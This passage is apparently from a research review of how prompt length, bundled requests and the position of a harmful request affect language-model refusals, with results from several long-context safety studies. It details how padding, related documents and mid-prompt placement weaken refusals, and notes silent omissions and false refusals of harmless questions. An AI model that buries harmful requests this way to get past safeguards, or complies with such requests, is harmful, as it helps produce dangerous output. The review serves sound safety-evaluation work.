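The range for Grok 4 Fast reflects a contradiction in the paper. The abstract gives the model's refusal rate at 200,000 tokens as about 10%, but the results section reports that the rate halved from 80%, which would leave it at about 40%. Both sections report a fall, but its size is uncertain.

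Grok 4 Fast refused much less often, but it didn't carry out many more harmful tasks. A fall in its refusal rate from 80% to 40% would triple the share of tasks it attempted, from 20% to 60%, and should roughly triple its harm score if it remained as competent. Instead, its scores on harmful and harmless tasks both dropped sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. At 200,000 tokens, it often neither refused nor did the work.

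DeepSeek-V3.1 may be the more worrying case, although its refusal rate changed much less. It remained competent on harmless tasks, and its harm score rose between zero and 50,000 tokens. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that a slight fall in refusals could be the reason. Weaker refusal can cause harm only if the model still works in a long prompt, and current models handle long prompts better than these did.

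Hadeliya and colleagues also suspect that something other than safety training triggers some of the extra refusals, such as those of GPT-4.1 nano. For example, a model that has lost track of its task in 200,000 meaningless tokens might say that it can't help, and a judge could record this as a refusal. GPT-4.1 nano's results fit this suspicion, since it also became much worse at harmless tasks. At 800,000 tokens, however, it refused less often than at 200,000 even though its competence had declined further, so refusals don't simply increase as competence declines.

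GPT-4.1 nano's refusals also varied with the type of harm, rising at shorter padding lengths for financial fraud and illegal activities than for other categories. Either the danger of the task or confusion could explain this difference. There is no obvious reason for confusion alone to depend on the type of crime, but fraud tasks tend to involve more steps, and the agents' performance declined faster on multi-step tasks, which could link the two.

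The timing of an agent's refusal also matters. Some agents in the study refused only after calling one or more tools, by which point a real agent might already have gathered information or contacted someone. These delayed refusals were a small minority, but they made up a larger share of refusals in longer prompts, especially for Grok 4 Fast. Refusals can therefore become less protective as prompts get longer, even if the refusal rate stays constant.

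The study is small, with 44 tasks in the main experiments, though Hadeliya and colleagues ran them at least three times. They reached the models through commercial services that may apply their own filters, and couldn't separate the effects of any filtering from the models' behaviour.

### Length and subject matter

People often attach long documents that are relevant to their request, unlike the random tokens and novels used in the tests above. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested this situation with 1,543 cases, each of which paired a risky instruction with documents on the same subject. The documents averaged 5,424 words. Crowd workers found the documents by searching the web for terms related to safety problems, wrote three instructions for each text, and kept the one most likely to draw an unsafe response.

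Of the 16 models, 14 gave safe responses in fewer than 55% of cases. The exceptions were Claude 3.5 Haiku, at 77.7%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 76.8%. Every model was safer when it received the instruction without the documents.

These figures are far worse than those for requests in books, but the two tests measure different things. Here the instructions asked the models to answer questions, write, brainstorm, summarise, rewrite or play a role, using the documents as material, so many cases fall between making a harmful request and merely supplying harmful material. Unlike a novel, the documents can also supply what a harmful answer needs. Without them, a model has less to work with, particularly in the summarising and rewriting tasks, which make up nearly a quarter of the cases. Some subjects, such as politics and religion, don't call for a refusal, and a careful answer would count as safe.

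The scoring also exaggerates the effect of adding documents. Lu and colleagues ran each long case twice, once with the instruction before the documents and once with it after them, and counted the case as safe only if both responses were safe. The instruction on its own needed only one safe response. If a model responds safely with probability *p* and the two responses are independent, both are safe with probability *p*², so the measured safety rate would fall even if the documents had no effect. The last column of this table applies that formula to the rate for the instruction alone.

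| Model | Instruction alone | With documents | Rate expected from the double test alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% | 80.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 76.8% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84.3% | 48.3% | 71.1% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 72.2% | 31.3% | 52.1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 44.7% | 20.1% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2% | 13.4% | 55.1% |

The double test could account for most of Claude 3.5 Haiku's decline and all of Mixtral's, but only about a third of Llama 3.1 8B's. Its real effect is probably smaller than the formula predicts, because two responses to the same instruction tend to agree. So the documents made most of these models less safe, but by less than the reported declines.

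Lu and colleagues tested whether the subject of the documents was responsible. In 400 cases, they compared the original documents with random words and with documents about a different safety problem, all of the same length. The two GPT-4o models and two Llama 3.1 models they tested were least safe with the original documents and similarly safe with the other two kinds of text. The differences were fairly small for the Llama models, which suggests that the presence of a long text, whatever its subject, caused much of their decline. The subject mattered more for the GPT-4o models.

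In a second test, Lu and colleagues varied the length of the document text. They chose 200 cases with more than 8,000 words of documents, cut the documents into 100-word paragraphs, and had GPT-4o mini rate how relevant each paragraph was to the safety problem. They then built shorter versions from the most relevant paragraphs. The Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as the text grew. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe with the first 500 words and changed little after that.

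Lu and colleagues conclude that relevance matters more than length for the GPT-4o models. This fits the earlier comparison, but the design allows another explanation. The most relevant paragraphs came first, so each addition made the text longer and, on average, less relevant. If length made the models less safe while lower relevance made them safer, the two effects could cancel and produce the same flat line. The Llama models' steady decline in safety is easier to interpret, since it continued even as the added paragraphs became less relevant.

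The early drop in the GPT-4o models suggests that tests starting at 16,000 tokens could miss the effect of shorter bundles. Five hundred words is about the length of a list of ten office tasks, and shorter than many emails with an attachment. If a short piece of related text can make a model less safe, a short bundle can too.

These tests used models from 2024 and deliberately risky instructions, so the rates are a poor guide to how often current models fail. An automated evaluator labelled the responses. It agreed with human labels in 92% of a 500-case check, which is accurate enough to detect the large drops but not the small ones.

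### Repeated text and the limits of the context window

Repeating harmful material lengthens a prompt without lowering the harmful share. When Chu and colleagues did this in their translation task, harmful replies became more common only on Llama 2 and Llama 3, by up to 7.8 and 21.1 percentage points respectively. The increases came near the longest input tested, which was at most half of a model's context window because the translation needed the other half. When Chu and colleagues pushed the open-weight models past their context windows, the output was mostly meaningless.

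Those limits are low by current standards. Llama 2 has a context window of 4,096 tokens and Llama 3 has one of 8,192, so their refusals weakened in prompts of only a few thousand tokens. GPT-5.2 refused or otherwise avoided full compliance with explicit requests in prompts many times longer. The prompt length at which a model becomes less safe evidently depends on the model.

A model's advertised context window doesn't reliably predict how a long prompt will affect it either. In the agent experiments, DeepSeek-V3.1 and the Llama models all changed most near the end of their windows, but DeepSeek refused more often while the Llama models refused less. Grok 4 Fast broke down between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, at most 5% of its window. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that models may have been trained mostly on short sequences, so they can accept long prompts without having learned to handle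 them well. Refusal could suffer for the same reason, since a model trained to refuse short prompts gets little practice at refusing a request thousands of tokens away.

The contents of the text had a much larger effect than repetition did. When tests changed the share or variety of hateful text without making the prompts longer, the rate of harmful replies changed by about 30 points or more on some models. These results concern harmful material, so they are weaker evidence about explicit requests, but like the comparisons by Lu and colleagues, they show that a model can handle one prompt much more safely than another of the same length.

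It is hard to give a single figure for the effect of length because the result depends on what the experimenter uses to fill the extra space. Copies of the harmful text make the danger more conspicuous, a novel makes it less so, and relevant documents can make the request look more legitimate or supply material for a harmful reply. Random tokens avoid these influences but may confuse the model. Testing several kinds of filler at each length would help, as would including a matching set of harmless requests to show when the model has simply stopped following instructions.

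### Long conversations

A prompt also grows over a long conversation, because the model receives the earlier messages again at each turn. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that several models gave fewer safe responses as users kept pursuing a harmful goal. The researchers say they did not set out to show that length alone caused the decline. Persistence is at least as plausible a cause, because each extra turn added another attempt to get the model to comply. An equally long conversation about office work might not have had this effect.

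Developers' own safety tests have the same limitation as evidence about length. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra resists attempts to defeat its safeguards better than GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories". OpenAI tested it with fixed adversarial prompts and with automated attackers that adapted to its replies over several turns. The tests left out the filters OpenAI uses in its products, so the results describe the model alone. But the multi-turn test varied the number of attempts an attacker could make, and a model has more chances to fail in ten attempts than in one, even if prompt length has no effect.

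Anthropic also tests harmful requests in single-turn and multi-turn settings. Claude Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in the multi-turn tests. The safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt, which precedes the user's message, improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests in both settings. These instructions also make every prompt longer, so added text can strengthen refusals as well as weaken them.

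## Where in the prompt the harmful request stands

Two prompts can contain the same requests in a different order. The request for a deceptive password message could be the first, the seventh or the last of the office worker's ten tasks. Moving it doesn't change the number of requests, the length of the prompt or the share of requests that are harmful, so position is easier to isolate than those three variables.

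Position can make a large difference in a true bundle. In Kim and colleagues' seven-question bundles, Llama 3.1's harmful completion rate ranged from 5% to 48% depending on position. Most other evidence on position comes from harmful material or from single requests surrounded by other text, and the results conflict on which position is safest.

| Study | What moved | What the model had to do | What the researchers measured | Safest position |
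|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | One hateful passage among five | Translate the text | Harmful replies | Last for Gemma and GPT-4 Turbo; the middle was worst for four of six models |
| Ghorbanpour and Fraser | A group of harmful sentences in a list | Give the numbers of the harmful sentences | Harmful sentences found | Beginning, with a partial exception for Mistral |
| Hadeliya and colleagues | A harmful task before or after random tokens | Carry out the task with simulated tools | How much of the task the agent completed | Unclear, because the score mixes refusal with competence |
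| Lu and colleagues | A risky instruction before or after documents | Follow the instruction | Whether the replies in both orders were safe | End, in two selected examples |

### One hateful passage among five

Chu and colleagues built texts of about 500 tokens from one hateful passage and four harmless ones, and moved the hateful passage through all five positions. Llama 3 produced harmful translations most often, 80.0% of the time, when the hateful passage came third. Llama 2's rate peaked at 51.1% when the passage came fourth. Gemma and GPT-4 Turbo also produced harmful translations most often when the passage was somewhere in the middle, and least often when it came last.

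The two Llama models were far more cautious when hateful text appeared alone. In the main experiment, Chu and colleagues paired the 94 original hateful passages with nine tasks. An automatic classifier flagged none of Llama 2's 846 replies and about two of Llama 3's. This is only a rough comparison with the position test, because that test used shortened passages and human annotators, and the harmless passages probably account for part of the increase. Still, a model can mishandle text in the middle of a prompt of only 500 tokens.

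The same team's test of the harmful share always put the hateful text first. In these results, four of the six models translated hateful text more often when it was in the middle, so that test may understate how often they would translate a small amount of it.

Vicuna and GPT-3.5 Turbo appeared to reverse this pattern because they gave fewer harmful replies when the passage was in the middle than when it came first. Chu and colleagues read the replies and found that the models had skipped the middle of the text and translated the rest, without refusing. This is equivalent to silent omission in a bundle.

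Chu and colleagues explain both patterns as a trade-off. A harmful request in the middle is more likely to get past a model's safeguards, but the model is also more likely to overlook it. If a model processes the request with probability *a*, and then refuses it with probability *r*, the harmful completion rate is *a*(1 − *r*). Moving the request can therefore make one model look safer and another look more dangerous. Suppose that moving it from first to third lowers *a* from 100% to 70%. For a model that never refuses, harmful completions fall from 100% to 70%. For a more cautious model whose *r* also drops from 80% to 20%, they rise from 20% to 56%.

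This explanation fits all six models, but it is an interpretation of their replies, because Chu and colleagues didn't measure the two probabilities separately. When the models wrote new posts on the text's topic instead of translating it, the middle positions raised the harmful rate only slightly, although the same four models still tended to do worst in those positions.

With roughly 90 passages, each rate has a standard error of 4 to 5 percentage points. The test can detect large peaks in these older models, but small differences between neighbouring positions could be due to chance.

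### Finding harmful sentences in different parts of a list

If a model overlooks harm in the middle of a text, it should also be worse at pointing it out there. Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested this with lists of about 1,500 tokens, where a quarter of each list was harmful. They put the harmful sentences in the first, middle or last third of the list, or spread them throughout.

Llama 3 found more of the harmful sentences in the first third than in the middle, and the fewest at the end. Qwen2.5 showed the same pattern. Mistral also did worst at the end, but in two of the three collections (offensive comments and toxic comments), it did slightly better in the middle than at the beginning.

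Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that Mistral is an exception because it uses sliding-window attention, in which each token can draw directly on only a fixed number of earlier tokens. They think this may give the middle of a prompt denser coverage than the start. That seems unlikely to matter here, because the original Mistral 7B had a window of 4,096 tokens, which would have covered the whole list.

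The lists also differ from a bundle with one harmful request. When the harmful quarter of the text is packed into one third of the list, that third is 75% harmful. At about 30 tokens per sentence, roughly 12 of its 16 or 17 sentences were harmful, so most of the harmful sentences had harmful neighbours, while the password request would have only harmless ones.

The answer format may also have contributed to the poor results at the end, because the models had to list the sentence numbers in ascending order. A model that wrongly flagged several early sentences and then stopped would miss the later ones, even if it could recognise them equally well. The models tended to flag about the right number of sentences but choose some of the wrong ones, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it.

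### A request before or after other text

Position affected agents differently, though the difference may not be in how often they refused. Hadeliya and colleagues placed random tokens before or after the description of a harmful task, using GPT-4.1 nano and Grok 4 Fast. Scores on the harmful tasks fell faster when the padding came after the description, so the agents completed less of a harmful task when it came at the beginning of a long prompt than when it came at the end.

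A lower score at the beginning of the prompt does not necessarily mean that the agent is safer there, because the score also falls when an agent is less competent. Suppose an agent refuses 40% of harmful tasks placed at the end of the prompt and earns 80% of the available points on the rest. Its average score is 0.60 × 0.80, or 48%. With the tasks at the beginning, it might refuse only 10% but earn just 40% of the points on the rest, which would lower its average to 36% even though it refused far less often.

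Hadeliya and colleagues did not report refusal rates for the two positions, so we can't tell from their comparison whether either agent behaved this way. They measured refusal rates at different prompt lengths with the padding after the task. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate might therefore have fallen not only because the prompt was longer, but also because the task was farther from the end.

Lu and colleagues collected data that could be used to answer the question more directly, since they tested every instruction both before and after its documents and collected 24,688 pairs of replies. But they combined the two orders into one safety rate, so readers can't tell from it which order was worse.

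The combined rate limits how much a model's safety rates for the two orders can differ. Claude 3.5 Haiku was safe in both orders in 77.7% of cases, so its two rates can differ by at most 22.3 points. Llama 3.1 70B was safe in both orders in 25.9% of cases, so its rates could differ by as much as 74.1 points.

Lu and colleagues also present two cases in which Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B followed a harmful instruction that came before the documents but responded safely when it came after them. They suggest that thousands of intervening tokens distracted the models from the instruction's harm. They chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases show that order can matter but not how often it does. In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that small models refused an early harmful request less often than a late one.

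Position can have less effect on refusals if a model refuses almost everything. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fully complied with none of the 100 requests hidden at random points in 64,000 tokens of book text. Random placement would put about 33 of those requests in the middle third of the text. If so, each model's true rate of full compliance there is probably below 9%.

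Gemini 3 Flash failed often enough in that test that position could have had a much larger effect, but its average doesn't show whether most of the failures came from one part of the book. The researchers examined position in a separate test, where models had to infer the harmful intent from scattered information, and found little evidence that the middle was worse.

These results don't rule out a large position effect in bundles, even for strong models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered most of the harmful questions in Kim and colleagues' bundles, so it could still have answered them much more often in some positions than in others.

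### Why the results disagree

Differences between models can't explain the whole disagreement, because Chu et al. and Ghorbanpour and Fraser both tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The model was worst at finding harmful sentences at the end of a list, but it produced harmful translations most often when the hateful passage was in the middle. Differences in the tasks, texts or measurements must account for this.

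**Detecting harm and refusing harmful requests (partly tested).** Ghorbanpour and Fraser told the model to look for harmful sentences, while Chu and colleagues told it to translate. A model can be good at finding harm when asked and still translate a hateful passage without checking it for harm.

Chu and colleagues tested part of this explanation by asking models to check for safety before translating. Harmful replies fell below 5% for five of the six models, and from 100% to 27.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each model acted consistently with its own safety judgment in more than 93.5% of cases, so many of the failures seem to come from models not making a safety judgment at all.

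That test used single hateful passages with no harmless text around them, so it doesn't show whether a safety check also removes the effect of position. If the check does, harmful translations should no longer be most common when the harmful text is in the middle. If Llama 3 then failed most often with harmful text at the end, where it was worst at finding harmful sentences, the difference in tasks would explain much of the disagreement.

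Neither of these two studies asked the model to carry out a harmful request, so they don't directly test whether models treat harmful requests differently from harmful text they are given to process. A model translating a text has to reproduce every passage, and may give each one little thought as it works straight through. A request tells the model what to do, and safety training trains models much more to refuse harmful requests than to refuse to process harmful text.

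The position effect was smaller when models wrote new posts, which is indirect evidence that how the material is used matters. A direct test would put the same harmful content in the same position in two prompts, as a request in one and as text to translate in the other. None of the studies in the table made that comparison.

**Distance from the reply (proposed but not tested).** Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that agents do better when the task comes at the end of the prompt because the instructions are then closer to where the agent starts work. Lu and colleagues explain their two examples similarly. Both explanations are plausible for a single request, but distance works differently in a bundle.

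Suppose a bundle has *n* requests of *a* tokens each, and the model answers them in order with *b* tokens each. The remaining requests and the earlier answers put (*n* − *k*)*a* + (*k* − 1)*b* tokens between the end of request *k* and the start of its answer. For ten requests of 50 tokens and answers of 200 tokens, this distance is 450 tokens for the first request and 1,800 for the last, even though the last request is closest to the start of the reply.

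The model should be least likely to refuse a harmful request in the last slot of this bundle if refusal weakens with distance from the request to its own answer, but most likely to refuse it there if refusal weakens with distance from the request to the start of the reply. Results from a single padded request can't distinguish these possibilities, because the reply contains only one answer.

The translation results count against distance as a complete explanation. A passage and its translation are roughly the same length, so each passage was about 400 tokens from its own translation in every position, and a constant distance can't produce a peak in the middle. Distance to the start of the reply falls steadily from the first passage to the last. That might explain why Gemma and GPT-4 Turbo did best with the hateful passage at the end, but not why they did worse with it in the middle than at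 the beginning. It also doesn't fit the results for Llama 3, which was worst at finding harmful sentences in the part of the list closest to the reply.

Earlier answers could matter for reasons other than distance. A model that has given six helpful answers might be more likely to give a seventh, much as earlier verdicts influenced later ones in Xie and Alanwar's labelling experiment.

Chu and colleagues read the replies and confirmed that Vicuna and GPT-3.5 Turbo looked safer when the harmful request was in the middle because they skipped it rather than refusing it. Counting only harmful replies would have ranked the positions wrongly for these models.

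Researchers could also make the opposite error and mistake a model's failure to find or use information for caution. *Not All Needles Are Found* reports that GPT-5 mini tended to refuse harmless questions when the facts it needed lay deep in a long text. A researcher who tested only harmful requests might conclude from such refusals that the model was more alert to danger at that depth.

Omission can't explain why Llama 2 and Llama 3 translated hateful passages in the middle of the prompt at high rates, because a model has to process a passage to translate it. If these models also skipped some middle passages, the counts would understate how weak their refusals were there.

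### Rotating one request through every slot

The effect of position still needs to be measured directly. An experimenter could write ten versions of the office worker's prompt, each with the password request in a different slot, and count the selective refusals, blanket refusals, silent omissions and completions. Every version would have the same length, number of requests and harmful share. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have published this full set of results.

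The nine harmless tasks would need to appear in several random orders, since their order can also affect the result. The experimenter should repeat the rotation with many different harmful requests and send each one alone as a baseline. A study would need about 290 independent bundles per slot to have the conventional 80% chance of detecting a fall in the refusal rate from 80% in one slot to 70% in another. For ten slots, that is 2,900 replies per model. Comparing the same request across slots could reduce the number.

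A second set of bundles should replace the harmful request with a harmless one of similar length and type, such as a message asking the colleague to move a meeting. Comparing the two sets would help distinguish, at each position, requests the model skips out of caution from those it simply misses. It would also reveal false refusals, because the model has no reason to decline the harmless message.

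Changing the order of the answers would help separate the effect of a request's position in the prompt from the effect of its answer's position in the reply. The experimenter could ask the model to answer the tasks in reverse order in half of the bundles. If the last slot were dangerous only when its answer came last, the likely cause would be the earlier answers or the distance from the request. If the middle slots were dangerous in either order, the model would more likely have trouble with the middle of the prompt itself.

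The experimenter would also have to record filter blocks separately from the model's refusals. An output filter that stops a reply as soon as harmful text appears would cut off nine harmless answers if the harmful request came first, but none if it came last. A user would see very different results even if the model treated the request identically in both positions.

Kim and colleagues came closest to this experiment, but their test included rules that discouraged refusals. Repeating it without those rules and sorting the replies into the four outcomes would show whether the 43-point range for Llama 3.1 reflects differences in how often the model refused or in how often it skipped the question.

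## Comparison with the lost-in-the-middle effect

Language models often make worse use of a fact in the middle of a long prompt than of the same fact at either end, which researchers call the lost-in-the-middle effect. Four of the six models that Chu and colleagues tested showed a similar pattern, doing worst with hateful text in the middle. The effect may not explain these results, because it mostly concerns overlooking text, and overlooking a harmful request is a different failure from agreeing to it.

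### The original experiments

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2024) used a question-answering task. Each prompt contained a real Google query and 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which held the answer. A search system had picked the other passages for their relevance to the query, so they were plausible distractions. Liu and colleagues varied the position of the answer passage and measured how often the models answered correctly. The scores below are for two models on 2,655 questions with 20 passages each.

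| Place of the answer passage | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 75.8% | 59.9% |
| 5th | 57.2% | 55.9% |
| 10th | 53.8% | 56.8% |
| 15th | 55.4% | 57.2% |
| 20th | 63.2% | 60.1% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy drops steeply when the answer is no longer in the first passage and partly recovers when it is at the end, which gives a U-shaped curve. With the answer in the tenth passage, the model scored slightly below the 56.1% it achieved with no passages. Claude 1.3's curve is much shallower, so the size of the effect already varied between models.

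The effect doesn't require very long prompts. Ten passages come to about 1,500 tokens, not much more than the office worker's list. At that length, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell from 76.8% with the answer in the first passage to 61.2% with it in the fifth and 62.4% with it in the last.

The second task tested retrieval without requiring the model to understand a text. The prompt listed up to 300 pairs of random identifiers, and the model was given one identifier and had to return the other in its pair. Claude 1.3 was nearly perfect, but another model scored as low as 45.6%. When Liu and colleagues stated the given identifier before the list as well as after it, every model became nearly perfect. The same change barely helped with the question-answering task.

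A bundle should be easier than either task in one respect, because the model has to answer every item instead of picking one out from many distractions. A numbered list also helps the model keep its place.

### Proposed causes

One explanation is the way most language models are built. Each token can draw only on earlier tokens, a restriction called causal masking. Information from an early token can therefore reach the end of the prompt by many routes through the tokens in between, and each layer of the model multiplies those routes. The last token has a short path to the output through residual connections, which carry each token's information directly from one layer to the next. Tokens in the middle benefit much less from either advantage.

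Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, worked out the consequences for a model with random weights. Let *x* be a token's position as a fraction of the prompt and *H* the number of layers. With masking alone, the token's influence on the end of the prompt is

(ln 1/*x*)^(*H* − 1) / (*H* − 1)!

With one layer, a token's influence is the same at every position. With two, it is 2.3 a tenth of the way through the input, 0.7 halfway and 0.1 at nine tenths. Residual connections add a spike at the last token, which completes the U-shaped curve. Chowdhury measured the predicted shape in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model, and the trained version kept roughly the same shape. However, the formula describes influence, not accuracy, and Chowdhury doesn't claim that training can't overcome the bias.

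In a later paper with the same main title, *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) put more weight on what models learn to do. They trained small models from scratch to recall lists of 64 items. Models that had to recall the whole list tended to start from its beginning, while those that had to recall only the last few items did best near the end. Training GPT-2 models on both tasks produced the U-shaped curve.

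The two accounts are compatible, since architecture could supply the initial bias and training could strengthen or weaken it. Salvatore and colleagues found no preference for the beginning in T5, which reads its input in both directions and so lacks the masking. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that the accuracy of Flan-UL2, another such model, varied by only 1.9 points across positions when the prompt was no longer than those it was trained on.

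Training can also greatly reduce the lost-in-the-middle effect. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) did this by training Mistral 7B on questions whose answers could be anywhere in texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens.

### How far current models still show it

The effect has nearly disappeared on the original task, at least in large models. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 20-passage layout with 500 questions per language. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 6.8 for the very small Qwen3-1.7B. GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap in the original experiment was 22 points.

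Most of the curves still have a faint U shape, but a gap of 2.1 points is only about ten questions out of 500. Because the gap is the best score minus the worst, it can never be negative, so chance alone could produce one that size. The new test was also somewhat easier, because Li and colleagues filled the prompts with random passages instead of relevant ones. This probably doesn't explain most of the improvement, since the 2023 models still showed a U shape when Liu and colleagues used random passages.

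Gemini 2.5 Flash did even better on a simpler test. McKinnon (2025), in *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, scattered 20 invented snippets of dialogue through the script of a television series and asked 26 questions about them, all in one prompt. The model answered all 26 correctly at each of seven lengths, up to 92% of the longest input it accepts. The questions were a true bundle of harmless requests, but they were simple and came together at the end, so the test provides little evidence about items that are hard to tell apart or that have long documents between them.

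Other studies have not always found this U-shaped pattern. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, tested six open-weight models and found the U mainly in prompts that filled up to half of the context window. In longer prompts, the advantage of the beginning faded and the models did better with later text. *HELMET* (2024), a set of long-context tests, showed a similar preference for later text in prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. The pattern also depends on the task. In *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, accuracy was lowest in the middle for tasks about words and paragraphs, but most models did best there when filling in a missing sentence.

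Chu and colleagues' 500-token texts filled about 12% of Llama 2's context window and 6% of Llama 3's, within the range where Veseli and colleagues found the U-shaped pattern. The office worker's list would fill about 0.1% of a million-token window, far below the 6% at which Veseli and colleagues began testing.

Reasoning before answering seems to help. DeepSeek-V3.2's scores varied less with position when Li and colleagues turned on its reasoning mode. In about two thirds of the cases where reasoning improved the result, the model without reasoning had failed either to reconcile conflicting passages or to pick out the most relevant one. So at least some of its errors did not come from losing the text entirely.

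However, writing a lot before looking something up can also hurt retrieval. In *RecaLLM* (2026), five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were much worse at retrieving a value if they first had to solve a mathematics problem to learn which value to retrieve. Writing six answers before reaching the seventh task in a bundle might have a similar effect, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Position can also affect answers when the relevant information is easy to find. Li and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with four short options and moved the correct one. The models generally did best when it came first, and accuracy did not recover when it came last. GPT-5.2's gap between positions reached 8.1 points in one version of the English test, about four times its gap with 20 passages. Xie and Alanwar note that earlier studies of batched questions also found that accuracy depends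 on an item's place in the batch. These results may be a better guide to bundles of short requests than results from searches through Wikipedia passages.

### Losing the request and misjudging it

The trade-off that Chu and colleagues proposed for translation also applies to bundled requests. A model that misses a harmful request (retrieval loss) silently omits it, which lowers the harmful completion rate, while a model that finds the request but fails to refuse it (judgment loss) raises the rate.

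The following numbers are invented, as an illustration.

| | Item found | Refused once found | Silent omission | Refusal rate | Harmful completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some items lost | 80% | 90% | 20% | 72% | 8% |
| No items lost | 100% | 90% | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Some items lost, weaker judgment | 80% | 70% | 20% | 56% | 24% |

The first two rows show that when the model stops losing items, its refusal rate rises by 18 points, but its harmful completion rate also rises, from 8% to 10%. A researcher who measured only refusals would see a clear improvement in safety and miss the slight increase in harmful output. Better long-context retrieval could therefore remove some accidental protection from models whose judgment hasn't improved.

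That protection is weak, though, because a small drop in the refusal rate can outweigh it. If the model misses 20% of the items, harmful completions return to 10% once its refusal rate on the remaining items falls from 90% to 87.5%. For a model that refuses 99% of the requests it finds, a drop of 0.25 percentage points would be enough.

If a model judges requests the same way regardless of position, the lost-in-the-middle effect should make harmful completions rarest and silent omissions most common in the middle of a bundle. The model should also skip harmless requests there about as often as harmful ones.

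The two losses may not be fully separate, because poor retrieval could cause poor judgment. A model might take in enough of the office worker's seventh task to write the message but give too little weight to the words that make it deceptive.

Veseli and colleagues have some evidence on this from logic puzzles, each paired with a simpler question about a fact needed to solve it. Llama 3.1 70B solved 76% of the puzzles when it got the simpler question right and 42% when it didn't, which is no better than guessing because the puzzles had yes-or-no answers. Once the models had found the fact, their accuracy on the puzzles depended much less on its position. If judging harm works the same way, a model that finds a harmful request should be about equally likely to refuse it in any slot. But recognising a harmful request is a different task from solving a logic puzzle, and a model can recognise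 harm and still comply.

### Separating the two losses in a refusal test

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* makes it possible to roughly separate the two losses in a real model. The researchers hid explicit harmful requests in book text. They also hid harmless requests on matching subjects and checked whether GPT-oss-20b could identify them.

| Length of context | Harmless requests identified | Safety ratio for harmful requests |
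|---|---|---|
| No book text | 95% | 100% |
| 16,000 tokens | 90% | 100% |
| 64,000 tokens | 75% | 99% |

If the model missed harmful requests as often as harmless ones, it missed about 25 of the 100 harmful requests at 64,000 tokens, and all of them counted as safe.

Correcting for this changes little. The model fully complied with one request out of the roughly 75 it would have found, so it avoided full compliance with 98.7% of them. It became clearly worse at retrieving requests but barely worse at judging explicit ones. The 75% is uncertain, because all of the percentages for harmless requests are multiples of five and there may have been as few as 20 requests. With 20, the true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. Even at 50%, the model would have avoided full compliance with 98% of the requests it found.

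The correction would matter more for a model that often complies. Gemini 3 Flash fully complied with 45 of the 100 explicit requests at 64,000 tokens. If it also found only 75 of them, it would have complied with 60% of those it found.

Judgment loss was far larger when the models had to infer the harmful purpose. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-20b inferred the purpose of 95% to 100% of comparable harmless requests, but its safety ratio for the harmful ones was only 40% to 53%. Trouble finding and understanding the material can't explain a gap that wide.

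The researchers also classified these failures at 16,000 tokens, using the model's written reasoning. At the lowest reasoning effort, the model failed to recognise the harm in 72.7% of cases, and in another 20.3% it gave a warning and complied anyway. At the highest effort, the figures fell to 13.0% and 10.0%. More reasoning therefore seems to reduce judgment loss as well as the position bias that Li and colleagues measured.

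The position test used the larger GPT-oss-120b. The researchers placed the relevant information near the start, in the early middle, in the late middle or near the end of the context, and the safety ratio hardly changed.

A flat result could in principle hide two effects that cancel out. A model would have a harmful completion rate of 40% at the ends of the prompt if it found every request there and refused 60% of them, and the same rate in the middle if it found 80% and refused half of those. That seems unlikely here, because the researchers report that GPT-oss-120b was also good at working out the harmless versions, so there was little retrieval loss to offset a difference in refusals. The model's judgment was probably about equally poor at every position. But this was one model, and the harmful purpose was never stated outright, so the result may not apply to an explicit harmful request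 in a bundle.

### Which position findings fit

Retrieval loss explains the results for Vicuna and GPT-3.5 Turbo well, since both skipped the middle of the text.

It can also explain why the agents in Hadeliya and colleagues' study completed less of a harmful task when the task description came before the padding, since an agent that has lost track of its task scores badly. This result fits the preference for recent text in very long prompts better than it fits the U-shaped pattern. Showing that pattern would also require a test with the description in the middle.

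The U-shaped curve doesn't fit Ghorbanpour and Fraser's results, because all three of their models did worst at the end of the list, where performance should recover under that curve.

Four models translated hateful text most often when it was in the middle, which is the opposite of what the lost-in-the-middle effect predicts. Llama 3 translated 80.0% of the hateful passages in the third position, so it refused at most 20% of them. The middle position weakened its tendency to refuse. The lost-in-the-middle effect could be part of the cause only if the model read the passage well enough to translate it but not well enough to recognize it as hateful.

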